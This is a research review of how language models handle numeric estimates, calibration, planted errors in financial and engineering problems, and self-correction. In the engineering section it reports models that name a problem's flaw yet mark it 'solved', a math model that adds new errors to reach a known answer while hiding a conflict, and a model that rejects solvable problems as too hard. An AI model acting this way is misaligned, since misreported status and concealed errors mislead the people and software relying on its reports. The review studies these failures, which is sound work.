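Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested such ranges with FermiEval, a benchmark of Fermi problems from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The answers are powers of ten. For small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, ranges that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the truth 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges did so 64% of the time.

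Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the misses. For example, the key gives 10¹³, or ten trillion, as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, about 40 times too few.

Hobor and colleagues found the same overconfidence in stronger models. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, so a check that flagged numbers outside those ranges would flag at least 56% of correct numbers. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning widened the ranges on average but didn't make them more reliable.

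A model's stated uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of which of its estimates are wrong. On OpenEstimate, models that were less certain about a health statistic tended to be further off, but this was not reliably true for pay or funding. In Zou and Liu's audit, the 95% ranges contained from 10% to 100% of the true effects, depending on the problem.

A method called conformal prediction can correct the model's ranges if you have a set of similar questions with known answers. Suppose you have 99 such questions and want 90% coverage. For each question, you measure how far the true answer falls outside the model's range, with a negative score if it falls inside. You then find the 90th smallest score. If it is 1.2 orders of magnitude, you extend both ends of every new range by 1.2 orders of magnitude. The true answer to a new question of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of falling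 inside the extended range.

The correction brought coverage close to the target in FermiEval. For the 99% ranges, it also cut a penalty score, which counts both width and misses, by 54%. Hobor and colleagues used a version that stretches each range in proportion to its original width, and it worked for most of their models and subjects. The guarantee covers the average over similar questions, so a correction based on health surveys may fail on company accounts. The correction also leaves the estimates as inaccurate as before, so checks that use the wider ranges catch fewer wrong numbers.

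### Number sense

Many sanity checks need skill with numbers more than knowledge of the world. Teachers call this skill number sense. It includes seeing that 248 × 4,012 must be close to 250 × 4,000, or that 70 × 16 must end in zero.

In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 4,800 multiple-choice problems to test whether models use such shortcuts. Each problem comes in three versions, in which the shortcut works well, helps a little or doesn't work. They tested five fairly small models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-30B.

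The models used a shortcut on 20% to 39% of the four-digit problems that had a good one when told only to reason step by step, and on 68% to 86% when encouraged to use estimation and easy calculation. With that encouragement, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on eight-digit problems with a good shortcut rose by 15 percentage points, but the two smallest models gained nothing overall or got worse. Most of these models could therefore do more rough calculation than they did unprompted, which is how a self-check usually has to happen.

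The models were also bad at recognising when a shortcut fits. Zhuang and colleagues asked the models whether each problem could be solved much faster by mental arithmetic, and GPT-4o mini answered yes every time, even for problems with no shortcut. GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered no for only 16% of those. Yet when given a finished solution, GPT-4.1 mini correctly identified whether it used a shortcut 91% of the time. Extra training on 500 maths problems, with shortcut solutions as the preferred examples, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems suited to shortcuts only from 65% to 68%.

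Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, on basic tasks such as comparing, converting and adding numbers. All three were better at recognising and comparing sizes than at calculating, which is a reason to prefer quick checks to full recalculation. Accuracy fell on longer numbers, from 77% to 40% for GPT-5.4 and from 82% to 50% for Claude. Extended reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on longer numbers from 63% to 85%, but it used 21 times as many tokens and lowered accuracy on shorter numbers from 93% to 86%.

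Models that did well with isolated numbers did not always do well with numbers in context. GPT-5.4 had the lowest scores on the basic tasks but the highest on arithmetic within a passage of text. On questions about lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98% and Claude 34%. Differences in numeracy may not explain some of these gaps. Claude did better on school maths problems with an added clause than on the simpler originals, which suggests that something else, such as the format of its answers, affected the scores.

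### Do separate estimates add up?

A model can run an identity check on its own estimates, without knowing the true values, by estimating a whole and its parts separately. A census tract is made up of one or more block groups, whose populations must add up exactly to the tract's. Shah and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 about 30 tracts and their 89 block groups, one area at a time, and averaged three answers to each question. The sum of the parts differed from the model's own estimate of the total by a median of 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 13% for Grok 4.7. Random variation between answers would explain only 5% or 6%. In the worst cases, the parts came to 42% more than the total for GPT-6.1 Sol and 78% more for Grok 4.7. With more reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied less between runs but added up no better.

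The cause was again a pull towards typical sizes. A model that answered based only on an area's type might always give 1,200 for a block group and 4,000 for a tract. Its block-group estimates would then add up to 2,400 in a tract with two block groups, far below its estimate for the tract, and to 6,000 in a tract with five, well above it. Real models used more information than this but made the same kind of error. Where one block group had ten times the population of another, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates typically differed by a factor of four and Grok 4.7's by a factor of 2.2.

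Pulling an uncertain estimate towards the average is sensible for a single area, but the average depends on whether the area is called a tract or a block group. Some tracts contain only one block group, so both names refer to the same place. In a second study of 300 tracts with three GPT models, the estimates for such places were 17% to 29% lower when the question called them block groups rather than tracts.

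Averaging a model's estimate of the total with the sum of its estimates of the parts made the total more accurate for every model. Asking for the total and all the parts at once made them add up, but usually made the block-group estimates less accurate. So when a model gives all the numbers together, the fact that they add up is weak evidence that they are accurate. Estimates from average density also always add up perfectly, and they were off by 62%.

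Inconsistency is more informative. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a similar test of probabilities. If a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing the Senate, an 80% chance of becoming law if it passes and no chance otherwise, it should give the bill a 40% chance of becoming law overall. For every model in the study, answers that broke this rule badly had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers that roughly obeyed it. The inconsistency did not show which estimate to correct, because the less accurate one differed from model to model.

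A model's estimates also depend on how it is asked for them. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B for the probability of a statement and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.29 on average when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's next-word predictions, and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out. With the first method, the model rejected both the statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs.

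## Tests with planted errors and impossible data

Researchers test whether a model notices a wrong number by planting errors in correct material and having the model judge both the altered and the original versions. Estimation tests do not measure this ability.

### One wrong figure in a company's accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) plants errors in the accounts of 43 large US companies, taken from their annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each test case has a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, with an average of 37 figures for the current year. The model has to decide whether the figures are consistent with one another.

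A program made each faulty case by moving one figure up or down, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes break a sum within one statement, and others break a link between statements. For example, the program might raise net income by 2% on the income statement but not on the cash flow statement, where it should be the same. A third group affects comparisons with the previous year, and a fourth alters any visible figure, to test whether larger errors are easier to find.

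The full collection has 1,985 cases, nearly all of them faulty. In spring 2026, Panda tested 14 language models on a sample of 105 cases, made up of the 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 faulty ones. Each model worked through a checklist of accounting relationships for each case and then classified it as clean or faulty.

| Model | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
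| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Seven models flagged all 105 cases, so their verdicts did not distinguish faulty cases from clean ones. They were right 59% of the time only because 59% of the cases were faulty. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 were barely better, each clearing only two of the 43 clean cases.

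Gemma 3 27B looks more useful in this test, where 31 of its 40 flags were correct, but most real accounts are less likely to contain an error than the test accounts. At the 5% error rate used in the earlier example, only 11% of its flags would be correct.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to judge every case correctly, but odd decimals made some of the planted errors easier to spot. Companies report in round units, such as whole millions of dollars, but raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million. The model mentioned the decimals in some of its explanations. When Panda rounded the planted figures to match the rest, Claude's catch rate fell to 79%, or 49 of the 62 errors, still with no false alarms. Rounding also cut Qwen 3 235B's catch rate from 94% to 84% but didn't change Llama 4 Maverick's. The figures for the other models all come from the unrounded version.

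The model raised no false alarms on the 43 clean cases, but that is too few cases to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 8%. Two later versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every clean set.

### Why correct accounts looked wrong

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to a real gap between figures, so bad arithmetic was not the main cause. For example, Cisco's accounts showed total current assets of $35.0 billion, but cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory came to only $18.2 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified accounts in the test did not list. GPT-4.1 added up the three listed items correctly and reported an error, and a calculator would have shown the same gap.

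An ordinary program had the same difficulty. Panda wrote one that checks 15 relationships, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms, because Panda had chosen relationships that hold exactly in the clean data. Across the full collection, it caught 53% of the planted errors. It caught every error that broke a link between statements, but only 31% of those that broke a sum and 14% of those that affected comparisons with the previous year.

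The size of an error made almost no difference, because detection depended on whether the program had a rule that involved the altered figure. These results are for a threshold of 0.01%. Raising it to 5% cut the catch rate to 22% and had no benefit, because there were already no false alarms at 0.01%.

Panda then extended the program to 30 rules, which caught every error but also flagged every clean set. One added rule required capital expenditure to equal all the cash a company spent on investing. The data left out acquisitions and sales of investments, so the two sides could differ by more than 1,000% even in accurate accounts. A mismatch proves there is an error only if the data include every term in the equation.

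Most of the language models behaved like the 30-rule program, partly because of the prompt. Its checklist included checking whether cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory add up to total current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment add up to total assets. These totals don't match for most companies. The prompt included an instruction to flag only genuine errors, but it also presented these sums as steps in a systematic audit.

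Two results suggest that the prompt was only part of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms with the same checklist, and MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean set even without a checklist. Panda also wrote a prompt that warns models not to assume that the visible items make up a whole subtotal, but reported no results for it. Until someone tests that prompt, the false alarm rates of 95% to 100% mainly show how models respond to a flawed checklist, and the rates could be much lower with a better one.

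### Other audit benchmarks

Much weaker models raised no false alarms in an earlier test. For *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 371 financial statements from large companies and had GPT-4 insert errors by deleting a row, changing a figure, adding a plausible extra row or moving a row to the wrong category. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged the statements alongside invented records of the underlying transactions. Both models gave the right verdict on every clean statement and on every statement with a single error in a sample of 150.

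The transaction records may have made this easier, because the models could compare the statements with them, whereas Panda's models had only the accounts.

The models could sometimes tell that a statement was wrong without being able to correct it. GPT-4 named the type of error in 90% of the single-error cases and found the faulty entry in 74%, but it completed only 4% of the audits, which also required it to explain the error, cite the relevant accounting standard and correct the table almost perfectly.

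Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, planted errors in the paperwork accountants use to prepare a balance sheet. They generated 230 bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, each bundle containing a contradiction. In one, an invoice charges no sales tax because the customer has an exemption certificate, but the certificate has expired. The model should report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

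In a test by Tumpati and colleagues, six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, noticed a contradiction in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%) and identified the right type in 994. They correctly identified 98% of bank statements with a wrong closing balance, but only 23% of claims for recoverable tax that the documents did not support. Tumpati and colleagues also used 480 bundles without a contradiction but don't report a false alarm rate, so it is hard to judge the 80% catch rate.

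Their results also show that helping a model with one check can make it worse at another. A program calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's own bookkeeping entries and showed the model where its reported balance sheet differed. The model then had one chance to revise. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models. But the share of contradictions they correctly identified fell by 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. It also fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but that could be chance. The feedback encouraged the models to reconcile the figures when they should have said that the documents could not be reconciled.

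### Engineering problems with no solution

The models in these financial tests were asked to look for errors, which a user who just wants a number rarely does. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested whether models object to a faulty problem without being warned.

One test has 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem has a solution, and the other differs by a single number or statement that makes the situation physically impossible. For example, a beam carries more load than it can bear, or a turbine disk spins faster than the speed at which it would burst. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million.

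Fourteen models attempted both versions without tools. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it said "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. A rejection is correct for the impossible version and a false alarm for the solvable one.

In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long lies on a bed that can push up on it but cannot hold it down. A load of 130 kilonewtons presses down near the middle of the beam, and another of 510 kilonewtons presses down 1.6 metres from the right end. The heavier load pushes the right side into the bed and tips the left end up. According to the calculation, the left end rises 3.49 millimetres, and the leftmost 2.15 metres of the beam lose contact with the bed.

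The two versions differ only in the reading of a gauge at the left end, which is 3.49 millimetres upward in the solvable version, as it should be, and 2.84 millimetres downward in the impossible one. The questions are the same in both, and include finding the length of beam still touching the bed.

Four models responded to the impossible version in four different ways:

- GPT-6-Astra answered "cannot solve". It explained that the left end should rise by about 3.49 millimetres, which contradicts the gauge.
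- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction. But it then ignored the gauge, answered the questions for a beam that lifts, and marked the problem "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 considered whether the end lifts, but took the gauge reading as confirmation that it stays down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading as a fact and built its answer on it.

Haiku 4.5 showed no sign of forming its own expectation. Fable 5.1 formed the right one and detected the conflict, but its status did not reflect it.

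### Stating the flaw and reporting "solved"

Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, attempted a total of 90 impossible problems and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies stated the flaw but still had the status "solved". In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected version of the problem. In the other, Opus 5 gave a figure that matches no possible state of the beam in the problem.

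An engineer who read the text would see the objection and might agree that the gauge was faulty. Eight of the 12 cases involved that kind of gauge, and setting aside a bad reading is natural. But software that read only the status would record a solved problem. The reply format also had a field for a one-sentence reason, which was required only with "cannot solve". Six of the 11 replies with a corrected problem mentioned the correction there, and the other five mentioned it only in the text. Agents can make the same mistake on long tasks when they find a problem and carry on.

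Older and smaller models tended to fail at an earlier point. Sonnet 5 made a relevant check but drew the wrong conclusion on 14 of the 30 impossible problems. Haiku 4.5 neither checked nor mentioned the flaw on 21 of them. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those 8 it still calculated results for the impossible situation.

Language models assigned these categories and were not given the name of the model that wrote each reply. No human expert checked the labels. However, Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the 12 replies with the solutions to the corrected problems and got the same count of 11.

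The best models showed fewer signs of checking on simpler material. Yang and Wang had another 20 pairs, each on a single standard topic. The seven models that were best at solving the harder problems missed 43 of the 140 impossible cases in this set, and 25 of those 43 answers showed no sign that the model had examined the flaw. In the harder set they missed 13 of 210, and all 13 of those answers included some relevant check or comment. The two sets have different kinds of flaw, so difficulty may not explain the gap.

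### Solving and rejecting are different skills

Yang and Wang measured solving ability separately, on 25 other problems of the same kinds. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) | Solvable problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
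| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Across all 14 models, those that solved more problems also tended to reject more impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. There were large exceptions, such as GPT-5.5, which solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 (16 versus 19) but rejected more impossible ones (28 versus 7).

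GPT-5.5 could reject more problems than it could solve, partly because rejecting a problem can take less work. A model only has to work out that the left end rises to reject the beam problem, but to solve it, the model has to say which end lifts and calculate four quantities, typically to within about 1%.

Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem. It solved the solvable version in 25 of the 30 pairs but rejected the impossible version in only five of those 25. It could find errors when asked to, but it usually didn't question a problem it had only been asked to solve. In a separate test with 21 correct worked solutions and 21 that contained a planted wrong step, it detected every error and raised no false alarms.

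gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 solvable ones, each time saying only that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of the 279 impossible problems they rejected. Without the solvable versions, gpt-oss-120b would have looked better than Opus 4.8, which rejected 7 impossible problems.

In older models, too, the ability to solve a maths problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the error in a wrong solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models existing wrong solutions and asked for the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it in 54% of the solutions to school-level problems, and in 64% when it could also see a correct solution. All the solutions being checked were wrong, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

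Qwen2.5-72B-Math was trained specifically to solve maths problems, but its accuracy on the school-level problems fell from 45% to 30% when it was given a correct solution. When Srivatsa and colleagues asked it to correct a wrong solution, it often left the original mistake in place and added new ones that led to the known final answer. A model that did this to its own work would hide a visible conflict without fixing the mistake that caused it.

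### Changing the reply options

The low rejection rates depended partly on what the models were allowed to reply. In a second round of tests, Yang and Wang gave four Claude models the 30 pairs in two formats. One format offered "solved" and "cannot solve", as before. The other replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a sentence naming the flaw. Neither prompt told the model to check the problem.

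| Model | Pairs | Impossible version rejected, old → new format | Solvable version solved, old → new | Both right, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, the models rejected almost every impossible problem. But three of the four solved fewer solvable problems, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each raised two false alarms, up from none. The change did more harm than good for Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected 27 of 30 impossible problems. Sonnet 5's gain is less certain because a usage limit cut its test short and six of its 16 attempts at impossible problems in the old format ended without a reply.

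The new format may have led models to check problems for flaws as well as report flaws they had already seen. In most of its first-round misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, so it needed more than a better label. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the word "flawed", the list of defect types and the request for a reason.

A direct instruction to check the problem seemed to work about as well as the new format. On nine of the pairs, five Claude models rejected 18 of 45 impossible problems with neither change, 43 with the instruction alone, 43 with the new format alone and 44 with both. Using both changes caused extra false alarms in five of the 14 models. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine impossible problems, and with both changes the number of pairs where it got both versions right fell from seven to four.

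Yang and Wang ran some of these tests a day or more apart and got different results. With the old format, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in the second round, although the prompts and the model's name had not changed. Anthropic might have changed the model behind the name, or its answers might vary more than three runs could show. Either way, a catch rate from a single run may not hold the next day. Changing the reply options is easier than training a model to object to invalid inputs, but its effects need repeated testing, including on solvable problems.

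### Planted errors and a model's own errors

A planted error usually breaks a relationship between figures that a model's own error would leave intact. Suppose a company has revenue of $500 million, costs of $300 million and a profit of $200 million. If an experimenter changes only the revenue, to $525 million, a check that profit equals revenue minus costs will catch the error. But a model that misread the revenue as $525 million while preparing the accounts would go on to calculate a profit of $225 million, and the accounts would pass the same check. Panda makes a similar point about fraud, in which people often alter several figures together to keep the accounts plausible.

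A model is also unlikely to share a planted error, because it has no particular reason to expect a figure that a program changed at random. The catch rate for planted errors therefore probably overestimates how often a model would catch its own errors of the same size and kind.

False alarm rates may also differ when models check their own numbers, and these tests could overstate them. GPT-4.1 raised its false alarm about Cisco because the simplified accounts it was given did not list $16.8 billion of the company's assets. A model that had prepared those accounts from the full ones would have had access to the unlisted assets and might have been able to explain why the listed items fell short of the total.

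Models made errors of their own on the accounting documents used by Tumpati and colleagues. In the 480 bundles without a contradiction, Gemini 3 Flash's bookkeeping entries implied the correct balance sheet 55% of the time, but the balance sheet it reported was correct only 23.5% of the time. In roughly a third of the bundles, then, the model could have found its error by adding up its own entries again. Prompts that guided the model through the task or told it to check its work changed the share of correct balance sheets by at most 2.5 percentage points.

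## Models checking their own answers without extra training

Telling a model to check its work made little difference to the balance sheets in FinBalance, and a study three years earlier had also found that self-checking didn't help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, with no new information. On school maths problems, two rounds of this lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7%, GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89% and Llama 2's from 62% to 36.5%. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it was more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell which of their answers were wrong.

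Earlier papers used methods that made self-correction look more effective than it was. Some experimenters used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% under that rule. In a constrained writing exercise, the request to revise contained fuller instructions than the original question. When both contained the full instructions, first attempts scored 81.8 and revisions scored 75.1. Comparisons also did not account for the extra text that self-correction generates. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another over nine responses reached 83% on the maths problems, but a majority vote over nine separate attempts reached 88.2%.

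All of those models are now obsolete. Many current ones reason at length before they answer and recheck their work unprompted. Researchers also know more about which requests and tasks make rechecking worthwhile.

### The same mistake under the user's name

A model that doesn't correct a mistake may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to recognise it but not check for it. To distinguish these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, or the user asks only the question and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets the model continue. The test has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions with errors that language models made.

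The 14 open-weight models in the main test, none of which used extended reasoning, corrected the user's mistakes far more often than their own supposed ones. Tsui measures the difference as

gap = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message).

The average gap between how often models corrected the user's mistakes and how often they corrected their own was 64.5%. This is a relative difference, not the share of errors left uncorrected. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's mistakes and 28.4% of its own has a gap of 1 − 28.4/80, or 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 41.4%.

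Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the gap by 89.3% on average. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of mistakes in its own reply, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With thinking on, it recovered from 89.4% without the added word. Other reasoning models also had little or no gap.

Tsui blames the examples that developers use to teach models how to answer. In five common collections, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer to write and read polished answers. In two large collections of reasoning transcripts, the typical example has 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 of these transcripts shrank Llama 3.1 8B's gap by 76%. The gap shrank on maths problems even though almost none of the transcripts were about maths, so the model had probably picked up a habit of reconsidering rather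 than new mathematical knowledge.

Every case in the benchmark contains a mistake, though, so the benchmark cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which was the problem with GPT-3.5. The word is also a strong hint that something is wrong.

Models had much more trouble catching mistakes they had made themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, or may have needed a different prompt. The 64.5% gap is therefore better evidence of how models treat errors that someone else has inserted into their answers than of how often they could fix their own.

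### Which tasks reward a second look

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 experiment on newer models and a wider range of tasks. One task was to set each of several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. The other tasks discussed below come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task.

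| Model | True/false conditions | Hard reasoning, open answers | Hard reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

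Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, fixed 74% of its wrong answers on the true/false task and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, it fixed 20% of its wrong answers and changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Across the 23 kinds of reasoning task, accuracy rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points for arithmetic with times and dates, 10.1 for counting objects and 6.1 for multistep arithmetic. It fell by 2.5 points on questions about sport and by 4.3 on film recommendations. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to check an answer to each kind of task. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gain, compared with 0.54 for ratings of how much reasoning a task needs. This fits the earlier argument that checking helps most when it uses a different and easier method than solving. It is also fairly encouraging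 for checking numbers, since arithmetic tasks had some of the largest gains.

The 2023 objections still apply in part. Stav and colleagues did not use the answer key, but they also did not compare a second look with a second independent attempt. On the open-answer tasks, they first prompted the model to be "a precise short-answer engine" and asked for reasoning only in the revision, so some of the gain may come from working the problem out properly for the first time. On the true/false task, they told the model to go through the conditions one by one only when revising. That makes the task a poor test of whether models check spontaneously, but it suggests that naming a specific check works better than asking for a general review.

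Stronger models may gain less from checking their own answers because their remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors on a set of maths problems, whereas a much more accurate DeepSeek model fixed 16.7%. But the DeepSeek model got 94% of 500 problems right, so it made only about 30 errors and fixed about five, and the difference could be due to chance. All the models were also worse at correcting an error when they were told where it was.

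### Recovering a hidden quantity

Asking a model to look for mistakes leaves it to decide what to check. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead give the model a specific test, in which they hide one number in the question and ask the model to work it out from the answer. For example, if the question says that Keith has 20 books and Jason has 21, and asks how many they have together, the test could hide Keith's 20 and ask the model to work it out from Jason's 21 and the total it gave.

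1. The model answers the question. Say it slips and answers 43.
2. A program replaces one of the numbers in the question, Keith's 20, with X.
3. The model receives a new problem, in which Keith has X books, Jason has 21 and the total is 43. It finds that X is 22.
4. The program compares 22 with the hidden 20. They differ, so 43 goes on a list of suspect answers.
5. The model tries the original question again, with a note that the answer is probably not 43. This time it answers 41. The same test now gives X = 20, and the procedure accepts the answer.

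The loop runs the hidden-quantity test for at most three rounds. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths from 78.6% to 87.1%, while an ordinary request to find and fix mistakes lowered it to 75.1%. The ordinary request made right answers wrong 9.1% of the time and fixed wrong ones 7.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% and 8.2% for the loop. Most of the loop's advantage over the ordinary request therefore came from leaving right answers alone. The loop also beat a majority vote over three attempts and used fewer tokens. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 97.6%.

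The test catches arithmetic slips, because the model is unlikely to make the matching slip in reverse, but it can miss misread numbers. If the model reads Jason's 21 as 12, it answers 32, then solves X + 12 = 32 to get X = 20, so the wrong answer passes. Hiding Jason's number instead would expose the mistake, because 20 + X = 32 gives 12, which doesn't match the 21 in the question. It would therefore be safer to hide each number in turn. Even that fails if the model misunderstands the question. If it calculates how many more books Jason has instead of the total, it will answer 1, and both hidden numbers will come out right.

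Some correct answers would also fail this check. If 130 people need 40-seat buses, the answer is four, but four is the answer for any number of people from 121 to 160, so a model asked to recover the 130 can only guess.

### Checking a guess before solving

Wu and Yao reverse the usual order by having the model check an answer before it solves the problem. Their prompt includes a guess at the answer and a warning that it may be wrong. For maths problems, the guess is always 1.

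In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the model starts by supposing that the ball costs $1. The bat costs $1 more, so it would cost $2, and the two together would cost $3 instead of $1.10. The guess is wrong, but the model has now written down that the bat costs $1 more than the ball and that the two prices add up to $1.10. Twice the ball's price is therefore 10 cents, and the ball costs 5 cents.

Checking the guess improved accuracy for models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and made answers 22% to 46% longer, depending on the test. The choice of guess hardly mattered, and 2025 worked about as well as 1. Gains were larger in maths than on graduate-level science questions, where models more often fail because they lack knowledge. On those science questions, the method brought Gemini 3 Pro to 94.9%, with about 30% fewer errors, but the test has only 198 questions, so this amounts to about four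 more correct answers. Wu and Yao also found a fair number of cases, especially among smaller models, in which the guess caused a model to miss a question it would otherwise have got right.

Checking an arbitrary guess improves the model's first answer but does not sanity-check it. For tasks such as programming, where 1 is not a useful guess, Wu and Yao have the model check its own earlier answer without the reasoning that led to it. On one set of programming exercises, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% at the first attempt and 90.2% after this check. It solved only 85.9% when it reviewed its earlier reasoning as well as its answer, and 84.8% when it made two separate attempts and got credit if either succeeded. On another set, however, the check did only about as well as two separate attempts.

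Leaving out the old reasoning has the same purpose as the audit regulator's proposed ban on circular expectations. On harder maths problems, accuracy collapsed over successive rounds for models that kept their full history.

### How often a recheck changes anything

Reasoning models recheck their answers without any special prompt. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in eight such models, using 3,427 maths transcripts from each. They found where each transcript first reached an answer and tracked whether that answer later changed. More than 90% of the later rechecks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

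A model that confirms most of its first answers may be checking well, since most of those answers are right. The share of wrong answers it fixes is more informative. If 80% of a model's first answers are right and rechecking raises accuracy by 3 points, it has fixed, on net, 3 of every 20 wrong answers.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at the checks that models make before they reach an answer. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in the transcripts. In Qwen3-8B, the model they examined most closely, 85% to 95% of these checks only confirmed an earlier result.

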